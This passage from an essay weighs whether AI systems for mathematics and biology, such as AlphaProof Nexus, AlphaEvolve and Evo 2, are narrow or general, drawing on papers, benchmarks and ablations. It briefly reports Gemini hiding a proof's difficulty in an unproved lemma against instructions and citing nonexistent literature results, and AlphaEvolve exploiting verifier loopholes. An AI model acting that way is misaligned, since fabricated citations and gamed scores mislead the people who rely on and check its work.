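*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system for unsolved problems. A user supplies a Lean file with the theorem and a "sorry" in place of the proof. Gemini 3.1 Pro reasons about the theorem in ordinary language, edits the file and reads Lean's error messages. It can leave gaps in the proof and return to them later.

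In the full version, Gemini can send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. In Tsoukalas and colleagues' example, AlphaProof proved all but one of the steps Gemini had proposed. Gemini identified the remaining step as too large, broke it into three lemmas and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved them all. The full version also applies evolution, AlphaEvolve's method of building on the better earlier attempts, to unfinished proofs. A cheaper Gemini model ranks these proofs by how promising they look.

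Tsoukalas and colleagues ran this version on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. These were all the open problems in the catalogue that volunteers had already stated in Lean. Nexus solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. One of the nine, Problem 125, involves two sets of numbers. The first contains 0 and all sums of different powers of 3, such as $1 + 9 = 10$. The second contains 0 and all sums of different powers of 4, such as $1 + 16 = 17$. The question is whether the numbers formed by adding a member of the first set to a member of the second always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to $N$, however large $N$ becomes. Nexus proved that they do not, because their share gets arbitrarily close to zero for suitable values of $N$.

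Two of the nine problems had been open since 1970. After the team published the proofs, someone noticed that a small change to a construction in the original 1970 paper would have solved both. The proofs were still new, but these two problems may have been easier than their age suggests.

The other large test used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. Gemini selected suitable conjectures and translated 492 of them into Lean. Nexus proved 44 that a manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproved.

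### How much did AlphaProof contribute?

Tsoukalas and colleagues then compared four versions of the agent on the nine solved Erdős problems. The basic version has only Gemini 3.1 Pro, an editing tool and feedback from Lean, and its parallel attempts run independently. The other three add AlphaProof, evolution, or both. The table gives success rates on the three problems where the versions differed most, with ten Gemini sessions running in parallel each time.

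| Version | Problem 125 | Problem 138 | Problem 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10% | 100% | 80% |
| Basic with AlphaProof | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Basic with evolution | 0% | 50% | 30% |
| Full (both) | 50% | 100% | 10% |

The basic version solved all nine problems at least once, which surprised the team. It was less reliable on problem 125. On problems 125 and 138, the full version cost between a fifth and a half as much per proof as the basic one, but on the others it cost roughly twice as much. These costs exclude AlphaProof's computing, about $60 per problem, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that including it would not change the ranking beyond the margin of error.

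AlphaProof's clearest contribution was on problem 125. Evolution never solved it without AlphaProof, but solved it in half of the attempts with AlphaProof. But each rate comes from only ten trials, and among nine problems, one gap this large could be partly luck.

The choice of problems also favoured the full version, because the test used only the nine that it had already solved. The test therefore could not reveal any problem that only the basic version would solve. Nobody knows how many of the 353 problems the basic version would have solved.

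Two further tests show how much depended on the general model. AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine problems with about 64 TPU hours for each. It was not at full strength, because the team used only its search and left out the training on variants that had worked at the Olympiad. The team also ran the basic version with two smaller Gemini models, and neither solved any of the problems. Giving one of them, Gemini 3.0 Flash, access to AlphaProof did not help. So these problems required a strong language model but not AlphaProof, although AlphaProof was useful on one or two.

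### The same conjectures without AlphaProof

At Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS OPEN*, gave the same 492 conjectures to general language models in a much simpler scaffold. The models could run commands, edit files and check how much of their budget remained. They had Lean, Mathlib and ordinary mathematical software, but no AlphaProof and no evolution. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, the results were:

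| System | Share of the 492 conjectures resolved |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% |
| AlphaProof Nexus, as reported by Tsoukalas and colleagues | 9% |

Each conjecture that a model resolved cost $6 to $10 on average. The Nexus team estimated a similar average, roughly $10, in correspondence with Adamczewski.

This comparison can't show that the elaborate scaffold was worse than the simple one. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 came out two to three months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model Nexus used, so the gap may come from better models. A fair test would run both scaffolds with the same model, but Adamczewski does not report one. He did keep the models the same when he tested additions to the simple scaffold, so that evidence is clearer. On a random subset of 100 conjectures, neither a more complex agent nor access to 476,000 mathematics papers raised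 the success rate.

The counts are also uncertain. Adamczewski used the formal statements as he found them, whereas people had reviewed the 44 that Nexus resolved. At least one of the newly "proved" conjectures looks like a misformalisation. It concerns whether one sequence matches another from a published paper, but the Lean version defines the second sequence as a copy of the first, so the proof is immediate. When Adamczewski ran a second proof checker, the count for Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 147 to 144. The Nexus paper reports 44 proofs, but the public repository contains only 38. But even if a third of Claude's 147 results were faulty, the rest would be more than twice Nexus's total.

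It is less clear how much the conjectures matter. Gemini excluded famous problems when it chose them, and one prolific mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of them. For nearly half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no outside links or references. Many of the conjectures may have stayed open because few people had tried to prove them. This limits what the results show about research mathematics, but it applies equally to Nexus and the newer models.

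### What a simple agent gains from Lean

Requena and colleagues built such an agent, AxProverBase, around a general language model with no special training in theorem proving. The model proposes a complete proof and Lean checks it. If the proof fails, the model tries again, using the error messages and notes from earlier attempts. It can also search Mathlib and the web. The team added these parts one at a time and tested each version on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of undergraduate competition problems in Lean.

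Without feedback, the models solved only about 5 per cent of the problems, even with 20 independent attempts at each. Letting the model see Lean's errors and revise its proof helped most. Memory came second, especially when the model kept its own notes, and the search tools helped less. In the full agent, Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as Gemini models, partly because the Gemini models kept trying to import parts of older Lean and Mathlib versions. Such mistakes made up 56 per cent of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 0.4 per cent of Claude Opus 4.5's.

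With Claude Opus 4.5 and up to 50 rounds of revision, AxProverBase solved 54.7 per cent of PutnamBench. AlphaProof solved 56.1 per cent using an average of 500 TPU days per problem, while AxProverBase cost an average of $12.60 per problem across all the benchmarks it was tested on. The scores are for different sets of PutnamBench problems, however, and AxProverBase could search the web, where it might have found an informal solution to translate into Lean. Still, it seems safe to say that by 2026 a general model with feedback from Lean could come close to the performance AlphaProof had reached through specialised training.

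### AlphaProof and Nexus under the five tests

| Test | AlphaProof | AlphaProof Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | One kind of task in several branches of mathematics | The same kind of task in more branches, sometimes at research level |
| Learning efficiency | Low, with about 80 million practice statements | Can take up a new field without retraining, but only after Gemini's vast pretraining |
| All computable environments | Probably very low | Probably low as a whole, though Gemini alone might do well in many |
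| Purpose and user requests | Prove or disprove a statement in Lean | Complete a Lean file, with optional guidance in plain language |
| Human adjustment | Someone must write or check the formal statement | The same |

AlphaProof is narrow on the first four tests. On breadth, if number theory and algebra count as different tasks for AlphaProof because they are different subjects, then each family of proteins should also count as a different task for AlphaFold 2. AlphaProof seems to belong at G.2 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the degree for closely related tasks with a common structure, one above AlphaGo.

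Lean can express questions that look nothing like competition mathematics, but this does not make AlphaProof general. Thinking that it does repeats the mistake of calling a laptop generally intelligent because it is equivalent to a Turing machine. One can write "White can force a win from this chess position" as a theorem in Lean, but AlphaProof would still have to prove it, and it already does poorly on Olympiad combinatorics.

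AlphaProof looks most general when judged by how little human adjustment it needs. The same network works on algebra, number theory and analysis without anyone changing its settings, so it would probably score well on Kriuk's index over that range. It fails in areas that Mathlib doesn't cover, so the team needed a second system for geometry. Requena and colleagues note that provers with specialised training can quickly lose their practical value as new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear. General models don't need special retraining, but they can also fall behind new versions, as the Gemini models' outdated imports show.

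Nexus is harder to classify. As a product it is specialised, because it does one thing with one kind of file. It offers no way to ask Gemini for anything else, so it is narrow by El-Mhamdi and colleagues' standard. But its users have applied it well beyond Olympiad subjects. It answered a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years, and helped with problems in graph theory and quantum optics. In optimisation, it found a better way to set an algorithm's step sizes and proved that this way was faster. If systems were judged by how they adapt to new fields, Nexus would count as more general than AlphaProof.

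### What Gemini and Lean each supplied

AlphaProof is therefore a narrow system, but Gemini wrote nearly all its practice problems, proposed the Olympiad answers and supplied variants of the hardest problems. Anyone who cites AlphaProof to support the sufficiency argument has to account for this dependence. One possible reply is that AlphaProof needed a good translator of mathematics, not a general model. Developers might have trained such a translator on mathematical text and code alone, as they did with AlphaProof's own network. This is plausible, but Hubert and colleagues used a fine-tuned version of Gemini, so we can't tell from their results whether a narrower translator would have been good enough.

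The later results fit the extrapolation argument better, because the general model does most of the proving. But they don't show that it succeeds because it is general. Gemini 3.0 Flash also accepts requests on almost any subject, and it solved none of the nine Erdős problems. Claude and Gemini are both general models, yet one proved three times as many theorems as the other, partly because it made fewer mistakes about Lean's current library. Success in these comparisons depended on how skilled the model was at mathematics and at writing Lean, not on how many other things it could do. Broad training may well be the best way to reach that level of skill, but testing this would require a comparison with an equally large model trained only on mathematics and code.

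All of these systems depended on Lean, which is not a learning system. AlphaProof used it to check which attempts had succeeded, and Gemini used it to find and repair its own errors. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined a sample of Nexus's failed attempts and found that Gemini had often hidden the whole difficulty of a problem in one unproved lemma, even when they had told it not to. In several cases, it described a missing lemma as an established result from the literature, but no such result existed. A reader might have accepted these proofs, but they did not count as complete in Lean.

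AI systems can also do mathematics without Lean, and Tsoukalas and colleagues mention models that have solved Erdős problems in natural language. Experts have to check those arguments by hand, which is slow and limits how many attempts a system can usefully make. Lean removes most of that work where Mathlib is mature, as in number theory and combinatorics, but people still have to confirm that each formal statement matches the intended problem. For instance, Nexus first solved problem 125 under an unintended meaning of "density". Maintainers then changed the statement to use "lower density", and Nexus had to prove the corrected version.

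## Is AlphaEvolve a narrow system?

AlphaEvolve has worked on a wider range of subjects than AlphaProof, from packing circles into a square to scheduling jobs in Google's data centres. But its tasks all have the same form. Someone supplies a program and a way to score it, and AlphaEvolve looks for a program with a higher score. Whether it counts as narrow depends largely on whether one judges it by the subjects of its tasks or by their form.

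### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

The user writes a description of the problem, a first program and a verifier. The first program can be as crude as a function that always returns the same number. Special comments in the code mark the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. In each round, Gemini receives one earlier program to improve and a few others as examples, and returns edits that each contain a piece of the old code and its replacement. The verifier often runs easy tests first so that it can reject bad programs using little computation. Promising programs go into the database as possible starting points for later rounds.

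The database keeps a varied set of programs as well as the best ones, since otherwise every round might refine the same idea. Novikov and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick proposals and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro to make fewer but better ones.

On many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve improves a program that itself searches for answers. The program gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to beat the best answer so far. One slow call to Gemini can therefore produce ordinary code that tries millions of candidates.

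### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind had already used the same basic loop in FunSearch, presented in 2023. FunSearch found better rules for packing items into bins and new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points in a certain kind of grid with no three on a line. It could change only one Python function of 10 to 20 lines, whereas AlphaEvolve can change whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of proposals from its language model, where FunSearch needed millions. FunSearch's verifier had to finish within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve's can run for hours on many chips at once.

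AlphaEvolve also uses a more general language model than FunSearch did. FunSearch used fairly small models trained only on code, and larger ones brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini, which can also read instructions, equations and research papers that the user adds to the prompt. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with stronger models. FunSearch is some evidence for the sufficiency argument, because it made mathematical discoveries without a general language model. But it doesn't show how well AlphaEvolve would work with a code-only model, because Google DeepMind changed the model and the rest of the system at the same time.

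### Multiplying two 4×4 matrices

AlphaEvolve's best-known result concerns matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices computes each of the 16 entries in the answer from four products, which makes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Two of his seven products are

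$$p_1 = a_{11}(b_{12} - b_{22}), \qquad p_2 = (a_{11} + a_{12})\,b_{22}$$

Their sum is $a_{11}b_{12} + a_{12}b_{22}$, which is the top right entry of the answer. The schoolbook method also uses two multiplications for this entry. The saving comes from reusing $p_1$ and $p_2$, with the other five products, to compute other entries.

Strassen's method can multiply two 4×4 matrices by treating each as a 2×2 grid of 2×2 blocks. It needs seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48. The gain grows when the method is applied to blocks within blocks. For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, six levels of blocks require $48^6$ multiplications instead of $49^6$, which is about 12 per cent fewer. The running time may fall by less, or not at all, because these methods also need many additions.

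Gemini improved the program that found the 48-multiplication method, but did not write out the method itself. The developers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that starts from random numbers and gradually adjusts them until they describe a valid way to multiply matrices. The verifier recorded the smallest number of multiplications each version of the program reached, and how often it did so from different random starts. Over a series of 15 changes, Gemini added random noise, altered how the program adjusted the numbers, and penalised values that were not close to whole or half numbers.

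Novikov and colleagues call this the first improvement on Strassen in this setting for 56 years. How impressive that is depends on the kind of arithmetic:

- In arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor, an earlier DeepMind system for finding such methods, had already reached 47.
- For ordinary numbers, other methods with fewer than 49 multiplications existed, but they don't work on blocks within blocks. A method that relies on $ab = ba$, for example, fails when $a$ and $b$ are themselves matrices.
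- AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, which include the square root of −1, even when the matrices contain only ordinary numbers.

The third restriction soon disappeared. In *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025), Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic changed the coordinates of AlphaEvolve's method to get an equivalent one that uses only fractions. It works in any arithmetic except the kind where 1 + 1 = 0. Their later paper, *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), improves its numerical accuracy and mentions that a similar result had appeared before AlphaEvolve's, so the claim to be first is doubtful. But nobody can rewrite that earlier method without complex numbers, so AlphaEvolve's discovery led to something new.

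AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other sizes of matrix. This broader system therefore went beyond AlphaTensor on much of matrix multiplication, the subject AlphaTensor was built for. It did so by producing another narrow system, a program that only searches for ways to multiply matrices.

### Open problems in mathematics

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75 per cent and improved on it in about 20 per cent. One improvement concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size. In 11-dimensional space, the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Some gains were tiny. On a problem posed by Erdős, for example, the bound fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924.

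In November 2025 Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published a larger study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems and includes the failures. AlphaEvolve again found the best known answer in most cases and a better one in several. One success was a new construction for the three-dimensional Kakeya problem on a finite grid with its own arithmetic, where the goal is to find the smallest set that contains a line in every direction. Deep Think, a version of Gemini for long reasoning, proved that the construction worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand.

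On a related problem, a single hint made a large difference. A set of points is a Nikodym set if every point of the space lies on a line whose other points are all in the set, and mathematicians want small ones. In a plane with $q^2$ points, AlphaEvolve at first found sets that left out only about $q \log q$ points. The team then told it that a set could leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points, which is far more when $q$ is large, but didn't tell it how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually found sets that left out about that many. On a new problem, nobody could have given it this hint with confidence.

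Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem. They usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, since practice with one problem helps with the next, and Georgiev's team, which worked on 67 problems, already knew the system well. Gómez-Serrano and Tao had also suggested most of the open problems on which the first AlphaEvolve paper reported discoveries, and had advised on how to state them.

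The 67-problem study concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding results that were already within reach but that nobody had had time to look for. The team thinks it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new idea, and that experts using traditional methods could probably have matched some of its improvements.

### AlphaEvolve on Google's own computers

Google's data centres have to assign each computing job to a machine. If a job uses nearly all of a machine's processors but little of its memory, the remaining memory may go to waste. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines:

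$$\text{score} = -\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and $m$ is the share of its free memory. If a job would take half of each on one machine, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1), or −3. If it would take half of the processor capacity but a tenth of the memory on a second machine, the score is −5.8. The formula therefore favours the first machine, where the job would take equal shares of both resources.

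Novikov and colleagues report that this rule recovers on average 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also found better ways to divide up the matrix multiplications used to train Gemini, which made the code for them 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. These are all Google's own figures, which outsiders cannot check without access to its data centres. AlphaEvolve also simplified a chip circuit, but this mattered less than it might seem, because Google's other design software found the same simplification independently.

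Gemini, a general model, helped write the formula, but the formula itself is about as narrow as a program can be and runs without Gemini. Someone could cite it as a case in which a narrow program brought the benefit, though it supports the sufficiency argument only if people or narrower systems could also have found it.

### What happens when parts of AlphaEvolve are missing

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on the search for matrix multiplication methods. They compared the full system with five reduced versions:

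- **No evolution:** Gemini receives the original program every time, so it cannot build on earlier improvements.
- **No context in the prompt:** Gemini gets no background information about the problem.
- **Small base model only:** a single small model makes all the proposals.
- **No full-file evolution:** Gemini can change only one part of the program, the function that measures error.
- **No meta-prompt evolution:** Gemini no longer helps to write the instructions in its own prompts.

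The full system did better than every reduced version, and the team concludes that each part brings a significant improvement. The "no evolution" and "no context" versions also scored lower on the kissing number problem, the only other task on which the team tested reduced versions. Each curve averages three runs on a combined score, so the gaps are hard to translate into multiplications saved or spheres added.

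These ablations are weak evidence about whether the base model has to be general, because the small model, though weaker, was not a specialist in code or mathematics. Georgiev and colleagues similarly compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much for input text and a thirtieth as much for output. On a fairly simple problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls, but beating the best published result with it cost only a few dollars. On the Nikodym problem, it never found the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two sometimes worked better than using only the best models, perhaps because the weaker model's proposals were more varied.

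### Simple sampling as an alternative to evolution

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested whether all these components are necessary in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*. Google has not published AlphaEvolve's code, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system, and compared it with two baselines. The first asks Gemini 2.5 Pro for many independent programs and keeps the best one. The second asks for a batch of programs, shows Gemini a random selection of those that ran without errors, and asks for another batch. It uses the programs' scores only to pick the best one at the end.

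They gave each method $20 per problem on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems. The first baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine, and the second did so on six. The results on four of the problems show how much the gaps varied:

| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent programs | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
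| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

AlphaEvolve's figures come from its developers, who probably spent much more and gave it more expert knowledge. It was far ahead on the kissing number, but evolution can't be the whole reason, because ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and did worse than both baselines. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck could have decided some close results. But they found much the same in other areas. For example, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten difficult optimisation problems.

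Restating a problem helped much more than changing the search. On the uncertainty inequality, every method had improved the previous bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large as the first. Expert advice in the prompt also helped ShinkaEvolve, which found its best circle packing in all three runs with the advice but in only one of three without it.

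### Dividing the credit

Gideoni and colleagues give most of the credit to the problem statement, the knowledge in the prompt and the verifier, all of which people set up around the search. Novikov and colleagues say every part of the system matters. The two studies conflict directly only on evolution, which they tested with different systems, different budgets and mostly different problems. Evolution, which builds on the best earlier programs, probably helps on some hard problems and is unnecessary on many others. The comparison of AlphaProof Nexus with its basic version also suggested this.

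Both baselines rely on a general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for every program, so their success may reflect how much the base model contributes. Open replications suggest that the base model does not have to be a closed one like Gemini. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system and examines whether smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can compete with more expensive closed ones. It also describes ThetaEvolve, a similar system that combines open-weight models with reinforcement learning and equalled or set records on some of AlphaEvolve's problems. The paper compares CodeEvolve with AlphaEvolve and ThetaEvolve using published numbers rather than new runs under equal conditions.

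A small open model can still be general if it learned from text on every subject. As with AlphaProof Nexus, these results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the model's breadth and how much from its skill, because they include no strong model trained only on code and mathematics. FunSearch remains the best evidence that a narrower model can be enough, but it handled only short functions.

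### Why AlphaEvolve is both specialised and generic

| Test | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|
| Breadth | Many subjects, but always the task of raising a program's score |
| Learning efficiency | No retraining for a new problem, but only after Gemini's vast pretraining |
| All computable environments | Unclear, because it needs many attempts at a problem and Legg and Hutter's agent gets only one run in each environment |
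| Purpose and user requests | Improve code against a score that the user defines |
| Human adjustment | A new verifier and starting program for each problem, and often expert advice |

AlphaEvolve accepts a narrow range of requests but works on many subjects, so Google Cloud's customer overview is correct to call it specialised and the 67-problem study is correct to call it "generic". A user cannot ask it to summarise a contract or explain a proof, although the Gemini models inside it can do both. But the same loop works on problems about spheres, data centres and chip circuits without anyone redesigning it. Google DeepMind (2026) also listed uses in physics, electricity grids and health research, though in an account meant to promote the system.

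The Google Cloud version of AlphaEvolve combines generic parts from Google with parts specific to each customer's problem. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, Google supplies the language models, the program database and the software that writes the prompts. Customers have to supply the verifier, because their uses are too varied for Google to write one that suits everybody. The service also adds the customer's own knowledge of the problem to every prompt, according to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which concerns a way to compute on data without decrypting it, engineers had to write expert instructions, a first program and a verifier before AlphaEvolve could start.

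AlphaEvolve therefore needs more human work for each new task than AlphaProof, which can use Lean as its verifier every time. It is more general than AlphaProof but much narrower than Gemini, and falls between G.2 and G.3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale. Its tasks share a common structure, as at G.2, but require knowledge from several quite different fields.

### The need for an automatic score

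AlphaEvolve can work on a subject only if a program can score the results. A single test can take around 100 hours of computing and can include a simulation, which widens the range of subjects it can work on. For the scheduling formula, Google used a simulator of its data centres and later confirmed the gain on the real machines. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to define in code, such as the simplicity of a program.

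AlphaEvolve works better when the score shows which failed attempts are closer to a solution. One of the 67 problems is to find how many cylinders can all touch one another. If the verifier counts only the pairs that touch, two cylinders that almost touch add no more to the score than two that are far apart. Georgiev and colleagues got better results faster with a score based on the distances between the cylinders.

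A score can also have loopholes. If a function must never fall below zero but the verifier checks it only at 1,000 points, a program can earn a high score with a function that dips below zero between those points. The team saw AlphaEvolve exploit such loopholes, as well as mistakes by cheap language models that helped with the scoring. Lean protects AlphaProof from most such errors, but each AlphaEvolve user has to write a new verifier and find its loopholes.

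Scoring candidate solutions cannot settle every mathematical question. A program can confirm that 593 spheres touch the central one by checking the distances, but scoring arrangements cannot prove that 594 is impossible. That requires a proof, and general language models have made more progress on proofs. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have resolved many Erdős problems, and that an internal model called Astra disproved a long-standing conjecture in a branch of mathematics far from AlphaEvolve's usual problems.

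In the laboratory sciences, the difficulty is often how long tests take. A laboratory that tested one proposal a day would need more than eight years to test 3,000.

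## Is Evo 2 narrow because it reads only DNA?

Evo 2 can do several different tasks with one network, although it looks even more restricted than AlphaEvolve because it takes in DNA and outputs probabilities or more DNA. It can rank mutations by likely harm, help locate genes in many species and write sequences as long as a small bacterial genome, and it does some of this without training for the particular task. It contains no general language model, so a component like Gemini can't explain these results.

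### What a model can learn by predicting the next base

A genome is a long string of four kinds of bases, written A, C, G and T. A genome language model is trained like an ordinary language model, but it predicts the next base instead of the next token. The training data doesn't mark where the genes are or what they do.

Training on DNA alone can still teach Evo 2 facts about genes, because those facts improve its predictions. Cells read the protein-coding parts of a gene in groups of three bases called codons, each of which stands for an amino acid or for "stop". Several codons can stand for the same amino acid, and they often differ only in the third base. GGA and GGC both mean glycine, for example. Changes to the third base therefore survive evolution more often than changes to the first two. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, the 2025 preprint that introduced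 the model, reports the same pattern in Evo 2's probabilities. A mutation in either of the first two bases typically made a sequence much less probable, and a mutation in the third had a smaller effect.

Similar clues exist outside the coding parts. Proteins that switch genes on attach to short sequences that recur near many different genes. In bacteria, genes with related functions also tend to sit close together (*Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model*), so one gene helps to predict its neighbours. Organisms with harmful mutations leave fewer descendants, so surviving genomes are a partial record of which sequences work.

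Some of these clues are far from the base in question. In most organisms the codons TAA, TAG and TGA all mean "stop", but in ciliates, a group of single-celled organisms, only TGA does. Evo 2 needed 4,000 to 8,000 bases of surrounding DNA to apply the ciliate rule, presumably because it used them to identify the kind of organism.

### Evo 2's data and design

Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 on 8.8 trillion bases of DNA from bacteria, archaea (also single-celled organisms), eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) and the viruses that infect bacteria. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion bases, so some of the DNA was repeated. The developers also trained versions with 7 billion and 1 billion parameters, and later added one with 20 billion. They left viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data for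 safety reasons, so even a model limited to one field can pose risks.

Evo 2's training collection contains only one human genome, the standard reference sequence. The model therefore learned about human mutations from differences between species, without any data on differences between people.

Training minimised the quantity

$$L = -\frac{1}{Z}\sum_t w_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

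Here $x_t$ is the base at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the model assigned to that base given the earlier ones. The weight $w_t$ is 0.1 in repetitive DNA and 1 elsewhere, and $Z$ is the sum of the weights. Without this weighting, much of the training would go toward predicting long repeats. The team also chose more DNA from in and around genes, because training on raw eukaryotic genomes had led to poor results on later tasks. So the developers' knowledge of biology shaped what Evo 2 learned, even though it trained without labels.

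Evo 2 can read 1 million bases at once. This would take a standard language model a great deal of computation, because it relies on attention, which compares every position with every other. Doubling the length of the sequence quadruples the number of comparisons. Evo 2's design, StripedHyena 2, combines some attention with convolutions, which slide filters along the sequence. With a million bases, it is up to three times as fast as an optimised standard design. In one test, Evo 2 retrieved a sequence of 100 bases hidden among a million random ones. This is good evidence of long-range recall, but retrieving a copy is easier than working out how a distant stretch of DNA affects a gene.

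*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, published in *Nature* in March 2026, adds laboratory tests of designs that the preprint had checked only by computer.

### How Evo 2 scores a mutation

The zero-shot score for a mutation compares the log-probabilities of the altered sequence and the original (reference) one:

$$\text{score} = \log p(\text{altered}) - \log p(\text{reference})$$

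Suppose the sequence has only four bases, ATGG. It starts with ATG, the codon where cells begin to read most genes. The probabilities below are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

| Sequence | Probability of each base in turn | Product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATGG (reference) | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.144 | – |
| ATCG | 0.5, 0.8, 0.02, 0.3 | 0.0024 | −4.1 |
| ATGA | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.108 | −0.3 |

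The first mutation destroys the start codon and makes the sequence 60 times less probable. It also changes the probability of the final G, because the model has read a different base before it. The second mutation barely changes the sequence's probability. Real calculations work the same way over thousands of bases.

A very negative score means that the altered DNA looks unlike the DNA that evolution has kept, but it doesn't identify the disease, the tissue or the mechanism.

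### BRCA1 and other disease genes

Some mutations in the gene BRCA1 greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. An earlier laboratory experiment had measured whether each of 3,893 single-base changes stopped the gene from working. Brixi and colleagues used these results to test Evo 2 in two ways.

The zero-shot test used only the score described above. Evo 2 did well on changes in the coding parts of the gene, and it beat every other model in the test on changes in the non-coding parts and on all the changes combined.

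For the second test, the team trained a small neural network to recognise the changes that disable BRCA1, using the numbers Evo 2 computes internally as it reads each sequence. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.95 on 779 changes held back for testing. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful change is scored as more harmful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On coding changes alone, the classifier reached 0.94 and outperformed AlphaMissense, Google DeepMind's specialised predictor for mutations that alter one amino acid. It also beat the zero-shot scores, but it had learned from about 3,000 measurements of the same gene, which the zero-shot scores did not use. Most genes have no such measurements.

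Evo 2's zero-shot results were mixed on ClinVar, a public database of mutations found in patients and their clinical significance. Evo 2 came fourth on single-base changes in coding DNA, behind AlphaMissense and two other models. It was best on non-coding changes, and on coding changes that insert or delete bases, which AlphaMissense cannot score.

Independent tests have been less favourable. In *RAGenome* (2026), Evo 2 predicted the effects of mutations with an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.92 for GPN-Star, a specialised model. *Beyond the Black Box* tested the 7-billion-parameter version on ACVRL1, a gene linked to blood vessel disorders. On the 39 mutations that all the predictors could score, Evo 2 had an AUROC of 0.71 and AlphaMissense had 0.94. Only 11 of these mutations were harmless, so neither figure is precise, but the gap is large.

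GPN-Star does better than Evo 2 with the help of an alignment, which lines up the matching stretches of many species' genomes and so shows directly which bases have stayed the same. *Predicting genome-wide functional constraints with GPN-Star* describes separate models for humans, mice, chickens, fruit flies, roundworms and thale cress, each trained with its own alignment and family tree. Evo 2 covers all these species with one network and no alignment. It was also ahead on most types of element in *RAGenome*'s gene-finding test, where models like GPN-Star struggle because they read only short stretches of DNA.

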